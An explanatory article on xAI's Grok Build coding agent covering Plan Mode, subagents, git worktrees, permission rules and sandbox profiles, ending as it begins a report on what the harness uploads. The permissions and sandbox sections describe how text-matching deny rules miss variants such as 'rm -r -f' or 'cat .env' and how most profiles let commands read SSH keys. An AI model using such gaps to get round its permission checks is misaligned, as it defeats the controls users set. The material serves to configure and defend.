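xAI itself recommends Plan Mode for only some tasks. It suggests using it when the architecture is ambiguous, the requirements are unclear or a restructuring would have a large impact. It advises against it for obvious bug fixes, renames, formatting and other changes with one clear path. A plan to rename a function would hardly tell the user more than the request did. Pure research doesn't need Plan Mode either, since the agent can explore and report without drafting a plan for changes.

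In headless mode, nobody is there to press `a`. Because the agent can enter Plan Mode by itself, a script could run into a review its author never asked for. Before version 1.0.1, such a run could fail when the agent requested approval. The 1.0.1 release notes list this failure as fixed but don't explain whether the harness now approves the plan, skips it or tells the agent to continue without an answer.

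Script authors can turn planning off. In its streaming mode with automatic approval, TanStack's adapter starts Grok Build with `--no-plan` and `--always-approve` so that Plan Mode can't hold up the run. xAI's headless page doesn't list `--no-plan` among the common flags, so a developer could easily miss it. With both flags set, nobody reviews the plan or the individual actions. TanStack requires a sandbox for every run, which limits the damage a bad run can do.

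When a code editor cancelled a plan through the Agent Client Protocol, Grok Build reportedly treated the cancellation as approval. The developer of a community extension for the editor VS Code described the fault in a reply to *Grok 4.5 sometimes think it is in the plan mode*, a thread OsamaAlBanna opened on Cursor's forum in summer 2026. The extension worked around it by instructing the agent to ignore the normal response and sending the user's real decision in a hidden message. This is a single report, and xAI may have fixed the fault since. Anyone who reviews plans in an editor can check by cancelling one in a scratch project and seeing whether the agent starts to build.

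## How do subagents share out a task, and how many can run at once?

Each subagent does its part of a task in its own context and returns only a summary to the parent agent. Launch coverage often put the maximum at eight subagents at once, but that number doesn't appear on xAI's pages. It seems to come from a February report about a different feature.

### How the parent agent delegates a job

For the model, delegation is one more tool call. xAI's changelog gives the tool's name as `spawn_subagent`. The parent writes a brief, which is a short description of the job, and the harness starts a session to carry it out. In xAI's example of a shop whose software has slowed down, the brief for one area might look like this:

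```
Type:    explore
Job:     Find out why some order requests have become slower.
Known:   The slowdown began after the release of 3 May.
Look in: services/orders/
Report:  Likely causes, each with file and line number,
         and anything you ruled out.
```

xAI's *Subagents* (2026), last updated on 21 July, describes the child sessions as independent, with their own context. The child therefore doesn't know what the user told the parent earlier unless the brief includes it. Without the "Known" line above, it might spend its time on code that nobody has touched for years.

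The child then runs the usual loop of tool calls and results. Once it replies with text and no tool calls, the harness passes that text to the parent as the result of the parent's call. This adds the text to the parent's context, but not the files the child read.

The parent agent can keep working while a subagent runs in the background. Since a release on 6 August, the harness has reminded it to continue the original task, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 393430ee4934* (2026). Subagents can also message each other, and Releasebot lists a change, dated 2 November, to how the screen displays these messages.

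Since version 1.0.85, released in November, a subagent that reaches its turn limit before finishing returns the work it has done and wakes the parent agent. If the user cancels the parent's turn while subagents are running, Grok Build prompts the user to choose whether to stop them too. Users can instead choose "always stop" or "always continue" in the settings, which are listed in xAI's *Reference*.

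### The types of subagent

Grok Build has three built-in types, which differ mainly in their tools:

| Type | Job | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| `general-purpose` | Any part of a task (the default) | Full set, including the shell and edits |
| `explore` | Finding things out | Read, list and search files only |
| `plan` | Drafting an implementation plan | No shell, no edits |

The `plan` subagent type is different from Plan Mode. A `plan` subagent only returns a draft to the parent agent, which can use it or not. Plan Mode's gate doesn't stop subagents from editing files, but this matters only for general-purpose and custom subagents, because `plan` and `explore` subagents have no edit tools.

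Developers can add their own subagent types, or replace the built-in ones, with files in `.grok/agents/` for a project or `~/.grok/agents/` for personal use. They can also turn types off and give each type its own model. For example, a team might run `explore` on a cheap, fast model and use a more expensive one for edits.

Plugins can supply subagents too. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 6e386420825b* (2026), these subagents have inherited the parent's MCP servers since 24 July, but they can't bring their own servers or hooks or give themselves a more permissive mode. These limits stop a downloaded plugin from expanding its own agent's powers.

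A persona changes how a subagent behaves without changing its type. xAI describes personas as overlays that affect only tone, focus and "contracts", which presumably means what the subagent has to deliver. A general-purpose subagent with a "cautious reviewer" persona can therefore still edit files. To prevent a reviewer from editing code, a team needs to restrict its tools through the subagent's type.

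xAI's pages are inconsistent about whether all this is on by default. According to the subagent page, it is on unless the user has changed the setting, but the settings reference gives 0, meaning off, as the default of the variable `GROK_SUBAGENTS`. Anyone whose session never delegates can try setting it to 1.

### Six explorers and a slow shop

In the demonstration in xAI's launch announcement, the user types "find the source of the p99 latency regression". The p99 latency is the time within which 99 per cent of requests get a response, and a regression means that this time has increased.

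Averages can hide this kind of problem. If 99 requests take 100 milliseconds each and the hundredth goes from 800 to 1,600, the average rises only from 107 to 115 milliseconds. The cause may also be in code that rarely runs, which makes it hard to guess where to look.

Grok Build starts six `explore` subagents, one for each area of the shop's software. The turn takes 54 seconds, and the token counter shows 39.8k. If that included everything the subagents read, they would average fewer than 7,000 tokens each, or several hundred lines of code. That is very little for a whole pricing engine, so the counter probably covers only the parent agent, or the numbers are illustrative.

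The demonstration doesn't show what the agents found, and they probably couldn't have confirmed the cause. The parent says it is splitting up "deploys, slow endpoints, DB plans, and cache hit rates". Cache hit rates are measurements of a running system, and a DB plan is the route a database chooses for a query. According to the July documentation, an `explore` subagent has no shell, so it can't run a query, time a request or read the git history. It can find suspicious code, but the parent or a general-purpose subagent would have to take measurements to confirm the cause.

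### What the split saves

Suppose each of the six children reads 60,000 tokens and returns a 1,000-token summary. The parent takes in 6 × 1,000 = 6,000 tokens. If it read everything itself, it would take in 6 × 60,000 = 360,000 tokens, more than the launch model's 256,000-token window. By default, the harness compacts a session at 85 per cent of the window, or about 218,000 tokens here. A single agent would reach that point during the fourth area, and would then compare the last areas with a shortened account of the first ones.

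Splitting the task among six subagents still means reading 360,000 tokens in total, but it may lower the bill, because the harness resends the context at every exchange and each subagent's context stays shorter. If each step adds 6,000 tokens, a subagent that takes ten steps sends 6,000, then 12,000, and so on up to 60,000, for a total of 330,000. All six together send about 2 million. One agent taking sixty steps in a single context would send about 11 million, if its window were large enough. The difference in price is smaller, since providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed, and each subagent needs its own copy of the instructions and tool descriptions.

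Splitting a task also saves time, but the speedup is smaller than the number of agents. For example, six jobs that last 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 14 minutes would take 40 minutes one after another and 14 minutes in parallel, because the parent has to wait for the longest job. That is not quite three times as fast with six agents, and a seventh would help only if someone could split the 14-minute job. The parent also needs time to write the briefs and compare the summaries.

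If the harness runs only some of the jobs at once and queues the rest, their order also matters. If it runs two at a time, the six jobs take 25 minutes in the order above, because the 14-minute job starts last, but 20 minutes if the longest job starts first.

### What a summary leaves out

Each subagent decides what to include in its summary without seeing what the others have found. Suppose the subagent reading the shared libraries finds that a recent change raised the time limit for database calls from one second to five. Nothing in the libraries is slow, so it reports "no performance problems found". The subagent reading the pricing engine finds that the engine queries the database when a cache of prices fails. This happens rarely, and the code is years old, so the subagent mentions the fallback in half a sentence or not at all.

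Together, the two facts could explain the regression. When the cache fails and the database is busy, a customer now waits up to five seconds, whereas the request used to time out after one. An agent that had read both files might have made the connection, but the parent can't because it never received the new time limit.

A better brief reduces the risk. The instruction "List every change to a timeout, retry or cache since 3 May" would have returned the missing fact even though the child didn't identify it as a problem. File and line numbers also let the parent reread the important passages using few extra tokens, and the user can read the subagent's full transcript, but someone first has to suspect that the summary is incomplete. As of June, pressing Enter or Ctrl-F on a subagent's entry opens the transcript, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 0.2.27* (2026).

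### When one job has to wait

Six agents that only read can all start at once. Jobs that change files may depend on each other, and UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of university course slides, gives a test for this. For each job, list the files it reads and the files it writes. Two jobs conflict if either one writes a file that the other reads or writes:

```
conflict = A writes something that B reads or writes,
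        or B writes something that A reads or writes
```

In the login example from Plan Mode, one job creates `jwtVerify` in `src/lib/jwt.ts`, and another changes the middleware to call it. The second job depends on the first one's code, so it should wait. Otherwise, its agent will have to guess how the function behaves. An agent documenting the old login system could start immediately, but the tests of the finished system have to come last.

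The test can miss a dependency that isn't in any one file. If one subagent writes code that issues tokens and another writes code that checks them, both need to agree on what a token contains. Otherwise their code may not work together, even if they edit different files. Separate worktrees stop them from overwriting each other's files but don't ensure this agreement. The parent can do that by putting the same description of a token in both briefs before it delegates.

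The slides also describe an experiment in which Anthropic had sixteen agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, and their fixes conflicted. Sixteen agents were no better than one until Anthropic used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the new compiler for the rest. Different agents got different files, so they ran into different bugs and could fix them in parallel.

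Even this division can miss faults that appear only when two particular files are used together, like the time limit and the cache in the shop. Finding these faults requires extra tests on pairs of files.

### Where "up to eight" came from

Two days after the launch, Vaughan (2026) wrote in *Grok Build Enters the Ring* that a single session could start up to eight subagents at once. Vaughan cites a news report, *xAI Enters the Coding Agent Race With Grok Build*, which describes the tool as running "up to eight parallel AI agents simultaneously". xAI's launch announcement shows six subagents but sets no maximum. The company's subagent page gives no number, and its product page mentions only the ability to "spawn parallel agents for testing and research".

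The limit of eight agents appears three months earlier in TestingCatalog's *xAI tests Arena Mode with Parallel Agents for Grok Build* (15 February 2026). The outlet had found an unreleased feature called Parallel Agents in the remote version of Grok Build, which was separate from the local command-line agent. The user would send one prompt to two models, Grok Code 1 Fast and Grok 4 Fast, with up to four agents each and so up to eight in total, then compare the answers side by side.

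Those eight agents would all have attempted the same task, whereas the terminal tool's subagents normally each do a different part of one. Vaughan's article doesn't distinguish between these arrangements in its warning that a task using N tokens with one agent could use up to 8N in Grok Build. That would be about right for eight complete attempts, but six agents reading six different areas read roughly as much in total as one agent would have read alone.

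### Arena Mode

In its February report, TestingCatalog also gave an early account of Arena Mode, based on traces it found in the code. It thought the mode would have agents collaborate or compete, "potentially scoring and ranking outputs automatically". TestingCatalog described Parallel Agents as a separate feature, in which the user would compare the outputs.

By the launch, some outlets were describing this guess as a finished feature. The news report that Vaughan cites describes Arena Mode as a layer that ranks competing outputs before a developer sees them. Vaughan calls it the tool's "headline differentiator" and says it scores outputs on correctness, style and whether they pass the tests. Digital Applied (2026) more carefully described it as an announced feature that wasn't yet active in the beta.

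There is no good evidence that Arena Mode ever shipped in the terminal tool. xAI's launch announcement, subagent page, settings reference and changelog entries for versions 1.0.50 to 1.0.92 don't mention it. TestingCatalog looked at real code, so xAI may well have built a prototype, then dropped or postponed it.

A user can get something similar by having the parent give three general-purpose subagents the same brief, each in its own worktree, and then ask a fourth to compare the results. This costs about three times as much as one attempt, plus the comparison, and the fourth agent may pick the wrong result.

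### The sixteen agents inside the model

Vaughan's article also says Grok Build runs on "Grok 4.3 beta Heavy", with a router that coordinates sixteen specialised models. This confuses the harness's subagents with a type of model that xAI sells. Grok Build launched on grok-build-0.1.

xAI's "Heavy" models do use several agents. Grok 4 Heavy, from 2025, has multiple agents work on the same input independently and then compare their findings, as the newsletter *Grok Raises Questions, Meta Poaches Talent, California Reframes AI Regulations* described it. According to Build Fast with AI's *Grok 4.20 Beta Explained 2026*, Grok 4.20 has four agents, one of which coordinates the others, and its Heavy mode has sixteen.

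The agents inside *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* run on the model provider's side. According to Cloudflare's listing, a program sends one request to one model and gets an answer back, as with any other model. Grok Build's harness doesn't start these agents, and they have no worktrees or entries in its Tasks pane. If the answer contains a tool call, the harness carries it out as usual. A Grok Build subagent, by contrast, is a whole session with its own loop and uses an ordinary model.

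Cloudflare lists a context window of 2 million tokens for the multi-agent model. Some launch reports gave Grok Build the same figure, so they may have taken it from there.

The confusion has some basis, because Grok Build's default model for web searches until 24 July was grok-4.20-multi-agent. A single search could therefore run several agents inside the model without the harness starting any. xAI then replaced that model with grok-4.5.

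### Limits in the code

The published source has had several limits since July, none of them eight. Most apply to workflows, which xAI introduced on 23 July for jobs too large for one conversation, such as reviewing every feature in a big set of changes. The model writes a script that divides the work into phases and starts many agents in each. According to xAI's *Workflows in Grok Build* (2026), each run has a budget of 128 agents, or up to 1,024 for big jobs.

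The budget is a total for the whole run. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src ed6d54364362* (2026) recorded a separate limit on how many subagents can run at once, which xAI doubled within two days. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 02d9359435d0* (2026) covers another limit, on whether subagents can start their own subagents and how many levels deep.

| Date in 2026 | Limit |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Workflows: 128 agents per run by default, at most 1,024 |
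| 27 July | Subagents: a new variable, `GROK_SUBAGENTS_MAX_DEPTH`, sets how deep they can nest |
| 4 August | Workflows: 16 agents at a time per run |
| 6 August | Workflows: 32 at a time by default, and the number is adjustable |
| 11 August | Subagents: a limit on how many can start, with the rest in a queue |

xAI advertised workflows as running "hundreds of parallel agents". With the August default of 32, a phase with 128 agents runs as a queue, and if every job takes equally long, it needs four rounds. The next phase can't begin until all of them have finished, so one slow agent can hold up the whole run.

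The 11 August entry is the one about ordinary subagents, and it gives no number. Tech Dev Notes says that large groups now queue "instead of exhausting file descriptors", the handles an operating system gives a program for its open files and connections. Before that, a parent that started too many children could apparently run out of them. The 6 August release had already added a variable, `GROK_MAX_CONCURRENT_SUBAGENTS`, whose name suggests that it sets the maximum, but the log gives no default. As of October, the settings reference doesn't list the variable.

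These limits are from the harness that xAI used before 30 November, and Cursor's harness may have different ones. To find the current limit, a user can ask for forty trivial `explore` jobs in a scratch project and count how many run at once.

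## How do git worktrees keep parallel agents from overwriting each other?

Agents in separate git worktrees edit separate copies of the project's files, and someone merges their work later. Grok Build can create worktrees for sessions and subagents, but it doesn't automatically create one for every subagent.

### Two agents in one directory

Suppose two agents share a directory and both need to add a page to a website. The list of pages is in `routes.ts`.

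| Time | Event | New pages in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agents A and B both read the file | none |
| 10:02 | A writes the file with `/quotes` added | `/quotes` |
| 10:03 | B writes its own version with `/returns` added | `/returns` |

B based its version on the text it had read at 10:00, so A's line is gone. Neither agent gets an error message, and both report success.

Grok Build's usual search-and-replace edits make this less likely, because B's edit would normally leave A's line alone. An agent can still erase another's work by rewriting the whole file, and two edits could collide if they ran at the same time. According to xAI's changelog, parallel tool calls that edit the same file have run one after another since version 1.0.44. The changelog doesn't specify whether this includes calls from different sessions.

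Even careful agents can overwrite each other's work when one tests the other's half-finished change. If agent A has renamed a function in only five of twelve files, agent B may "repair" the project by restoring the old name, which breaks A's rename.

Git commands cause trouble too. If B commits everything in the directory, the commit includes A's half-finished work. If B switches to another branch, the files change for A as well.

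### What worktrees share

The manual page of Git distinguishes the main working tree, which is the project's original directory, from linked working trees, which users add with `git worktree add`. For example, this command creates a second directory next to the project and starts a branch called `quote` in it:

```
git worktree add -b quote ../shop-quote
```

The new directory has a full set of project files, but not a second copy of the history. According to Git's documentation, it shares everything with the original repository except a few files such as HEAD and the index. HEAD records which commit or branch the directory is on, and the index lists what will go into the next commit.

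| Shared by all worktrees | Separate in each worktree |
|---|---|
| All commits | The project files on disk |
| Branches and tags | HEAD |
| The stash list | The index |

B's separate index lets it commit its own work without picking up A's, and its separate HEAD lets it switch branches without changing A's files. The worktrees share branches because Git stores them under names that begin with `refs/`, which worktrees generally share. As Coder's *Worktree Runtime* points out, a commit made in one worktree is therefore immediately visible in the others. Nobody has to upload or download anything before merging.

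All worktrees share one stash, the list of changes a user has set aside to restore later. If two agents each stash their changes, one may restore the other's. Since version 1.0.73, Grok Build's `--restore-code` option restores the right stash even if another worktree has changed the list in the meantime.

Git normally refuses to check out the same branch in two worktrees. Otherwise, a commit in one would move the branch forward while the files in the other stayed the same. One way around this restriction is a detached checkout, in which HEAD points directly to a commit instead of a branch, so any number of worktrees can start from the same commit.

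### Starting a worktree in Grok Build

Grok Build uses detached checkouts. xAI's *Worktrees* (2026), last updated on 21 July, gives their location as `~/.grok/worktrees/<repo>/<name>`, outside the project folder. These are the main ways to start a session in one:

```
grok -w                                # new worktree
grok --worktree=quote "add quotes"     # choose its name
grok -w --ref main "fix the test"      # start from main
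grok -w -r <session-id>                # resume an old session
```

The equals sign in the second line matters, because without it the tool could take the prompt for the worktree's name.

A new worktree starts from the current HEAD and includes the user's uncommitted changes, whereas plain `git worktree add` checks out only committed files. Copying the changes lets an agent finish a function that the developer has half written, but it also mixes the agent's work with the developer's in the same diff. With `--ref`, the agent gets a clean checkout of the named branch or commit instead.

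Developers usually configure git to ignore installed libraries, build results and files containing passwords. The changelog for version 1.0.64 implies that new worktrees don't include these files, so a project may not run in its worktree until someone sets it up there.

Inside a session, `/fork` copies the conversation so far into a second session. xAI's page on sessions lists two options, `--worktree` and `--no-worktree`, which control whether the fork also gets its own copy of the repository. A developer who can't choose between two designs could fork the session after the agent has explored the code and have each session build one. Since both sessions would edit the same files, the developer would need `--worktree`.

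Before version 1.0.54, released in September or October, a shell command run in a worktree fork could edit the original checkout.

Scripts can use worktrees too. Headless sessions have accepted `--worktree` since version 1.0.19, and their JSON output now includes the folder used. The command `grok worktree create`, added in version 1.0.42, makes a worktree without opening a session.

Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.21* (2026) lists three ways to create a worktree, called linked, standalone and git. The changelog elsewhere mentions a "standalone worktree clone", which suggests that the standalone mode makes a separate repository. Commits made there wouldn't show up in the original until someone fetched them. Running `git worktree list` in the project folder shows which worktrees are linked to it.

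All of this describes the tool before it moved to Cursor's harness. To check that the isolation still works, users can create a file in the worktree and make sure it doesn't appear in the main directory, a test from KDnuggets' *Git Worktrees for AI Development*.

### Subagents have to request one

xAI's launch announcement put this as an option: "you can launch subagents in their own worktrees". The July documentation is consistent with that. Subagents "can also request worktree isolation" when the parent agent delegates parallel work.

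Worktrees are optional in Grok Build, but some reports said that every subagent gets one. Digital Applied wrote two days after the launch that Grok Build ran up to eight subagents, "each in own Git worktree". It added that neither Claude Code nor Codex CLI had such a feature, but Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* describes one in Claude Code. Noqta wrote that each subagent runs in its own worktree "on a separate branch", and gave the command `grok build --agents 4` as an example. xAI's worktree page doesn't include that command, and Grok Build's worktrees start with a detached HEAD, not on a branch.

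A subagent without a worktree apparently edits the parent's directory, so when a developer asks for several changes at once, the edits can collide as described above. A developer who assumes that isolation is automatic won't look for these collisions.

Automatically giving every subagent its own worktree would be wasteful, though. The six `explore` subagents in xAI's example of the slow shop can't edit anything, and making six more copies of the project would delay them. Even a subagent that does edit may need to work in the parent's directory, for example to run tests on code the parent has just written. A separate copy made before the parent wrote that code wouldn't include it.

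The user can ask for isolation in the prompt, for example with "give each subagent that edits code its own worktree". The model decides how to carry out that request, so the user can check the result by running `grok worktree list` once the subagents have started.

### A clean merge that breaks the build

Here is an invented example in an online shop written in TypeScript, a language whose build step checks that function calls match their definitions. The function `shippingCost` takes a weight and a country. The developer wants it to take a single `Parcel` object instead, and also wants a new page for shipping quotes. After committing all existing work, the developer starts one agent in each of two terminals:

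```
grok --worktree=parcel "make shippingCost take a Parcel"
grok --worktree=quote "add a page for shipping quotes"
```

Agent A changes the function in `src/shipping.ts` and updates every call to it that it can find:

```
-export function shippingCost(kg: number, country: string) {
+export function shippingCost(parcel: Parcel) {
```

Agent B reads the old function in its own worktree and creates a new file, `src/quote.ts`, that calls it:

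```
import { shippingCost } from "./shipping"
export const quote = (kg: number) => shippingCost(kg, "DE")
```

The project builds in both worktrees, and both sets of tests pass. A can't have updated B's call, because `quote.ts` doesn't exist in A's worktree.

The developer now reviews A's work and saves it on a branch:

```
cd ~/.grok/worktrees/shop/parcel
git switch -c parcel
git add -A
git diff --staged
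git commit -m "Make shippingCost take a Parcel"
```

The second line creates the branch, which the detached checkout didn't have. The third stages all changes, including new files, which a plain `git diff` would leave out. If the agent has already committed its work, `git diff main...HEAD` shows it instead. The developer does the same for B's work on a branch called `quote`, then returns to the main checkout and merges both:

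```
cd ~/code/shop
git merge parcel
git merge quote
npm run build
```

Both merges succeed without a conflict, but the build fails:

```
src/quote.ts: Expected 1 arguments, but got 2.
```

To merge two branches, git compares each with their last common commit. It reports a conflict when both have changed the same or adjacent lines in different ways. Here only A changed `shipping.ts` and only B added `quote.ts`, so git takes both changes. It compares only text, so it doesn't connect the call in one file to the function in the other.

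The build catches this mistake. If A had instead swapped the order of two numeric parameters, the project would have built without errors and charged customers the wrong amount. Only a test that covered the new page and ran after the merge could have caught that.

Checking which files each job reads and writes, the rule from the previous section, would have revealed this dependency before the jobs started, because B reads a file that A writes. Worktrees let both agents finish undisturbed, but the dependency remains, and the problem appears at the merge. The developer could have avoided it by running A first, though B would have had to wait, or by giving both agents the new definition of `shippingCost` in their prompts.

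If the jobs have already run in parallel, it's safer to combine them outside the main checkout:

```
cd ~/.grok/worktrees/shop/quote
git merge parcel
npm run build
```

This works because linked worktrees share their branches. The build fails here too, but the main checkout is still intact, and agent B can correct the call in the directory where it wrote it. Once the build and tests pass, the developer merges `quote` into the main checkout, which also brings in A's work. With five or six agents, merging one branch at a time and building after each merge makes it much easier to tell which combination of branches caused a failure.

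xAI leaves the merging to the user. Its advice is to "land changes with ordinary git", and its worktree page describes no automatic merge. The user can run the commands or ask an agent to run them. An agent can often resolve conflicts, but it then decides whose version of a line to keep, so the result needs a review of its own. The page also doesn't explain how a subagent's changes get from its worktree back to the parent's directory. A sensible request is for each subagent to commit to a named branch and include that name in its summary.

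The developer in the example committed everything first because uncommitted changes complicate the merge. Otherwise both worktrees would have started with the same unfinished edits, and `git add -A` would have put them into both branches. The merge would then probably have failed, because Git doesn't overwrite uncommitted changes in the main checkout.

### What two worktrees still have in common

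A worktree separates project files and nothing else on the machine. If both agents use the same test database and A renames a column, B's tests fail even though B's files haven't changed. This is the same half-finished-change problem, but git can't prevent it because it doesn't manage the database.

Network ports can cause a subtler mistake, in which one agent tests another's code. A web server listens on a numbered port, often 3000 during development, and normally only one program can use a port at a time. If A's server is already using port 3000, B's may fail to start or move to 3001. If B then opens port 3000, it sees A's version of the site and draws conclusions about its own.

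Developers usually set the database address and the port in a file called `.env`, which they keep out of git because it contains passwords. A new worktree may therefore lack the file. Copying it gets the project running but points both agents at the same database and port. Each copy needs its own values, such as a database called `shop_quote` and port 3001.

Caches cause problems less often. Package managers keep downloaded libraries in the user's home folder, and worktrees can usually share them safely. But a build tool that stores results under a fixed name outside the project may mix up two versions of the code.

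Agents in different worktrees also run under the same user account, with the same access keys and cloud logins, so any agent can publish to the live site or delete a branch another needs. Agents can also use a full path to edit files outside their worktree, which the sandbox is meant to prevent. Since version 1.0.67, a worktree also uses the "always allow" permissions the user saved in the main checkout, unless the user turns this off.

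### Disk space and clean-up

Suppose a project has 200 MB of files, 1 GB of history and 800 MB of installed libraries. A linked worktree needs its own files and usually its own libraries, so it takes up 1 GB once it's ready to run. Six worktrees would take up 6 GB, while six separate clones would take up 12 GB because each has its own copy of the history.

Each worktree also takes time to set up. KDnuggets lists installing the project's dependencies as a step in creating one. A two-minute install would take longer than a small edit, such as the 21-second change to a documentation page in xAI's launch example, but it would hardly matter for a task that takes an agent an hour.

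According to the July documentation, worktrees stay on the disk until the user removes them, even after the session ends or the user deletes it. These commands manage them:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `grok worktree list` | Lists the worktrees that Grok Build tracks |
| `grok worktree show <id>` | Shows details of one |
| `grok worktree rm <id>` | Removes it; `--dry-run` gives a preview |
| `grok worktree gc` | Clears entries whose folder is gone |
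| `grok worktree gc --max-age 7d` | Also removes worktrees idle for seven days |

Since version 1.0.1, `grok du` has shown how much space they use.

The same documentation is out of date in describing `gc` as running only on request. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 3af4d5d39897* (2026) found the first code for automatic clean-up in the source released on 21 July, the day xAI last updated the page. Version 1.0.5, from the second half of August, began removing worktrees automatically "when safe".

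According to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5163763e703c* (2026), the clean-up keeps any worktree that contains uncommitted, untracked or ignored work, or commits that exist nowhere else. It also saves commits that aren't on any branch, using names that begin with `refs/grok/reclaimed/`, so the user can recover them. The `--force` option doesn't skip these safety checks. Installed libraries are ignored files, so if they count as work, the automatic clean-up will leave many of the largest worktrees in place.

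Later releases made manual removal safer. In version 1.0.50, `rm` stopped removing worktrees that were in use or had unsaved changes, unless the user added `-f`. Two releases later, xAI fixed a bug that had let `rm` and `gc` delete a worktree while an open session was using it. The same release stopped `rm` from deleting directories that Grok Build hadn't created.

Commits made in a detached checkout can also be lost. If an agent doesn't create a branch for them, only the worktree's HEAD leads to them, and git may eventually delete them after the worktree is removed. Running `git switch -c` before removing the worktree creates a branch that keeps the commits in the shared repository.

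## What limits the agent's actions and the data it sends out?

Grok Build limits the agent in two layers. Permissions determine whether a tool call runs, and the sandbox limits what an approved call can do to files and the network. Plan Mode's edit gate is separate from both. None of them restricts what the harness itself sends to the company, and in July 2026 a researcher found that the harness was sending entire repositories.

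The settings below come from documentation and release notes dated June to November 2026, so they all predate the move to Cursor's harness.

### Permission modes and rules

The default ask mode asks the user for approval, while always-approve mode skips the prompts. Auto mode lets a classifier decide, but may still prompt for dangerous calls. According to Releasebot, prompts for shell commands have shown since 2 November whether the automatic review blocked the command or couldn't review it. Always-approve runs even `rm`, which deletes files, unless a deny rule or a hook forbids it. Users can set their default mode in their personal settings, but a project's settings file can't change it, so a downloaded repository can't switch on always-approve.

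Even ask mode allows some calls without a prompt. According to a June copy of the documentation kept by Tech Dev Notes, these include reading and searching files, web searches, and shell commands such as `ls`, `git status` and `cat`, which prints a file. The agent can therefore open a file of passwords without asking, and the contents go to the model with the rest of the context.

Users can adjust this with allow and deny rules. These two let the agent use git but not publish its work:

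```
[permission]
rules = [
  { action = "allow", tool = "bash", pattern = "git *" },
  { action = "deny",  tool = "bash", pattern = "git push*" },
]
```

A deny rule always overrides an allow rule. An explicit allow rule covers even dangerous commands, so one that matches `git push` lets it run without a prompt unless a deny rule blocks it. Clicking "always allow" in a prompt permits less, because Grok Build still asks before running `rm` or `git push`.

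A deny rule can easily block too much. xAI's June example allowed `git *` and then denied `*`, which under xAI's stated rule would have blocked git as well. By July, xAI had changed the denied pattern to `rm -rf *`.

A deny rule can also easily block too little, because its pattern matches the text of a command, not its effect. `rm -rf *` covers commands that start with `rm -rf`, but apparently not `rm -r -f build` or a Python script that deletes the same folder. Similarly, a rule that stops the file tool from reading `.env` doesn't block `cat .env`, which needs its own rule. Before version 1.0.75, released on 4 November, Grok Build also silently skipped rules it couldn't parse, so a typo could disable a deny rule.

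The harness checks hooks first, then rules, then its list of safe commands, and finally the permission mode. It splits combined commands and checks each part, so approving `ls` in `ls && rm -rf /` doesn't also approve the deletion.

### Sandbox profiles

The sandbox relies on the operating system, through Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. It is off by default. The command `grok --sandbox workspace` turns it on with one of the built-in profiles, which xAI's *Sandbox* lists as of 21 July:

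| Profile | Can read | Can write | Network for child processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `off` (default) | Everything | Everything | Allowed |
| `workspace` | Everything | Current folder, `~/.grok/`, temporary files | Allowed |
| `devbox` | Everything | Top-level folders except `/data` | Allowed |
| `read-only` | Everything | `~/.grok/`, temporary files | Blocked, on Linux only |
| `strict` | Current folder and system folders | Current folder, `~/.grok/`, temporary files | Blocked, on Linux only |

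"Everything" means whatever the user's account can reach. Child processes are the programs the agent starts, such as a test runner. On a Mac, `read-only` and `strict` still limit file access but don't block the network. The harness's own connections to the model and web tools stay open in every profile.

Four of the five profiles let the agent's commands read the whole disk, including `~/.ssh`, where developers keep the keys that log them into servers. Read access is enough to steal those keys. The June documentation promised that this folder and several others with credentials were always protected against writing, but made no such promise about reading. The July page instead warns that the built-in profiles don't permanently protect these folders.

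A custom profile can close the gap:

```
[profiles.guarded]
extends = "workspace"
restrict_network = true
deny = ["/home/ana/.ssh", "**/.env"]
```

Unlike a permission rule, the deny list here applies to the file itself rather than the wording of a command, so it should stop both `cat .env` and a Python script that reads `.env`.

### Installing a package under three settings

Suppose the agent is about to run `npm install date-fns`, which downloads a JavaScript package. A package can include a script that runs during installation, and attackers sometimes hide malicious code in these scripts.

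Under the default settings, ask mode with no sandbox, Grok Build asks the user to approve the command that installs a package, but it can't show what is inside the package. If the user approves, the installation script can do anything the user could, such as reading the SSH keys and uploading them.

With always-approve and the `workspace` profile, the script runs without a prompt. It can't change files elsewhere on the disk, but it can still read the keys and send them out. A harmless package may fail to install because npm keeps its cache in the user's home folder, where this profile doesn't allow writing. Adding `--cache /tmp/npm` moves the cache to a folder where npm can write.

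In ask mode with `strict` on Linux, the download fails even after the user approves the command, because npm runs as a child process without network access. On a Mac, the download would go ahead, but the script couldn't read keys outside the project. A developer who wants to use `strict` on Linux has to install the libraries outside the sandbox before starting the agent.

xAI's example of a locked-down script runs into the same problem. It allows `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, but also selects `strict`. On Linux, `gh` would pass the permission check and then be unable to reach GitHub.

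### Version 1.0 and the controls for companies

Since version 1.0.0 in August, permission prompts have shown complete scripts, and users can expand long commands. A user who sees only the first lines of a script may approve what looks like a test run and miss a deletion at the end. eWeek reported that the release also fixed the sandbox's startup in large directories. Resuming a remote session now restores only the conversation unless the user adds `--restore-code`, which restores files too.

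Companies can enforce settings for all their developers in `/etc/grok/requirements.toml`, a file that only an administrator can normally edit. According to xAI's *Enterprise Deployments* (10 August), it overrides the user's settings and any sent by the company's servers. It can require a sandbox profile, restrict logins to the company's team, and turn off always-approve. If the file turns off always-approve, Grok Build also rejects catch-all allow rules such as `*`, which would otherwise have the same effect as always-approve.

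Two other permission modes suit scripts. `dontAsk` blocks any action that lacks an explicit allow rule, except for the built-in safe operations. `acceptEdits` approves file edits but prompts for shell commands.

Grok Build also reads parts of the policy file that companies use for Claude Code, including its permission rules. But it ignores the file's setting that stops users from bypassing permissions, so companies have to block this separately in Grok Build.

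### What the harness was uploading

The main evidence comes from *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026), in which a pseudonymous researcher tested version 0.2.93 on a Mac. The researcher routed the tool's traffic through mitmproxy, a program that decrypts and records network requests. The test repositories contained fake passwords and unique markers, so any text that left the machine could be traced to a file.

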